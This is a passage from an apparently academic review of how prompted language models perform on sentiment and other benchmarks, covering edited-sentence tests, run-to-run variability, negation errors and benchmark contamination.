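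*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) compares three leading prompted systems, which had no training on the test datasets, with smaller fine-tuned models. The prompted systems scored 13 to 16 points higher on BRIGHTER but 17 to 22 points lower on GoEmotions, so neither result alone could establish how well they recognise emotions.

A prompted model's error rate can also depend on whether it reasons in writing before it answers. *GTA* (2025) reports that Qwen3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, got 45.9% of items right on SST-5, the five-label version of the sentiment treebank, when it answered directly and 50.6% when it reasoned first. A comparison between a benchmark and a targeted test therefore needs to use the same prompt and way of answering for both, or the difference in error rates may come from the set-up.

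### Edited sentences and negation in newer models

Cho and colleagues compared two kinds of test on the same SST-2 sentences. They asked GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and another open model, Hermes 2, for the sentiment of a sentence and of an edited version, then checked whether the two answers were related as expected. The expected relation failed in about a quarter of the sentiment tests. They also compared the answer on the original sentence with SST-2's label, which gives four possible outcomes:

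| | Expected relation holds | Expected relation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence classified correctly | 59% | 22% |
| Original sentence misclassified | 13% | 5% |

In 22% of the tests, the model agreed with SST-2's label on the original sentence but apparently got the edited one wrong. An ordinary benchmark run would have marked the model correct in these cases. In another 13%, the model made the same mistake on both versions, which a test that only compares the two answers would record as a pass. Across all four tasks in the study, checking answers against labels found more faults than comparing them with each other.

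The 22% includes false alarms. For instance, replacing "great" with "superb" may reasonably raise a sentiment score, but under the test the score should stay the same. In the study's hand-checked sample, an average of 62% of failures were real. At that rate, the 22% would fall to about 14%. The models also misclassified 18% of the original sentences by SST-2's labels, more than three times the error rate that Berdichevsky and colleagues found for Llama 3.3 70B. The prompts, the scoring or the weaker models must account for much of that difference, so the absolute rates are less reliable than the finding that failures occur in both off-diagonal cells.

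Prompted models also vary from run to run. A fine-tuned BERT normally gives the same answer to the same sentence each time, but a language model that writes its answer may not. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failed tests nine times. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, and 62% failed in at least six. The overall failure rate may still be about right, because some tests that passed the first time would fail on another run. But a developer who finds one failing case needs to rerun it before trying to fix it.

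Negation remains a weakness in newer models, both on the SST-2 sentences that Otmakhova and colleagues edited and on other tasks. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tests whether a model gives another answer when the prompt rules out its first. Models often repeat the answer they gave without the negation. They also tend to favour a particular answer whenever a prompt contains a negation, which can make them look more capable than they are. For example, a model that usually answers "Paris" when asked for a European capital other than some named city will be right when the prompt excludes London or Rome and wrong when it excludes Paris, so a test that never excludes Paris would miss the defect.

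*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which Truong and colleagues tested GPT-3 and related models on six negation benchmarks. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse, unless they had also been trained to follow instructions. The paper also describes a 2026 audit in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation. These tasks differ too much from classifying film reviews for the rates to apply to SST-2, but the results make it unlikely that only BERT had trouble with negation.

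### Benchmark items in the training data

Developers who fine-tune BERT on SST-2 know which sentences they held out of training, but a general-purpose model learns from huge amounts of web text, which may include the benchmark. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, defines contamination as exposure to benchmark data during training. SST-2 and MRPC have been public for over a decade, and anyone can download the validation labels for SST-2, MRPC and QQP. Berdichevsky and colleagues list contamination as a limitation of their results, and Cho and colleagues noticed that models sometimes answered suspiciously well on badly garbled text.

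Contamination can make a benchmark under-estimate defects, but the size of the effect depends on how much the model remembers. Suppose a model has memorised a share *c* of the items and gets all of them right, and its error rate on unfamiliar items is *e*. Its measured error rate is then

> (1 − *c*) × *e*

If a model's true error rate is 10% and it has memorised a fifth of the benchmark items, its measured error rate is 8%. A model with a true error rate of 30% would have to have memorised 83% of the items for its measured error rate to be 5%. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain the largest gaps, and BERT has them without any exposure to the benchmark items.

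Researchers seldom know *c*. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites estimates of contamination as high as 91.8% and notes that websites and derived datasets quickly copy new benchmarks. Even a benchmark with restricted access can leak when one model is trained on another's output. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) explains that outsiders struggle to check for contamination because companies often keep their training data secret and modern models show only weak statistical signs of having been trained on a text.

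Targeted tests can also leak into training data. CheckList's templates have been public since 2020, so the OpenAI models may have done well on human-written sentiment cases partly because they had seen similar ones. GPT-4o's higher failure rates on the newer AI-written templates fit that explanation, but Llama 3 70B failed less often on those templates. GPT-4o may also have failed more often because the AI-written templates are harder or less reliably labelled.

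*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, to look for memorisation. Average accuracy across six models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 56.4% on paraphrases, and to 54.5% on versions that described people or things indirectly instead of naming them.

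That is weak evidence of memorisation. With 100 questions, each model's accuracy has a standard error of about 4 to 5 points. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 58.8% on the original questions to 67.7% on the paraphrases. DeepSeek-R1, a model built for reasoning, got only 29.2% of the original questions right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in how the researchers scored its answers. Leaving out DeepSeek-R1 would increase the average drop on paraphrases from 5.1 to 6.9 points. Indirect wording can also make a question harder in itself, because the model must first work out who or what the wording refers to.

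*Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (2025) found that models did worse on benchmark questions they had memorised than on others. The formula above assumes that models perfectly recall the correct answer to any question they have seen, so it probably overstates how much having seen a question helps.

Rewording SST-2 sentences has so far revealed little dependence on memorization. In Otmakhova and colleagues' experiment, casual rewrites rarely changed whether GPT-5 classified a sentence correctly. A model that relied mainly on remembering the original wording should have lost far more accuracy.
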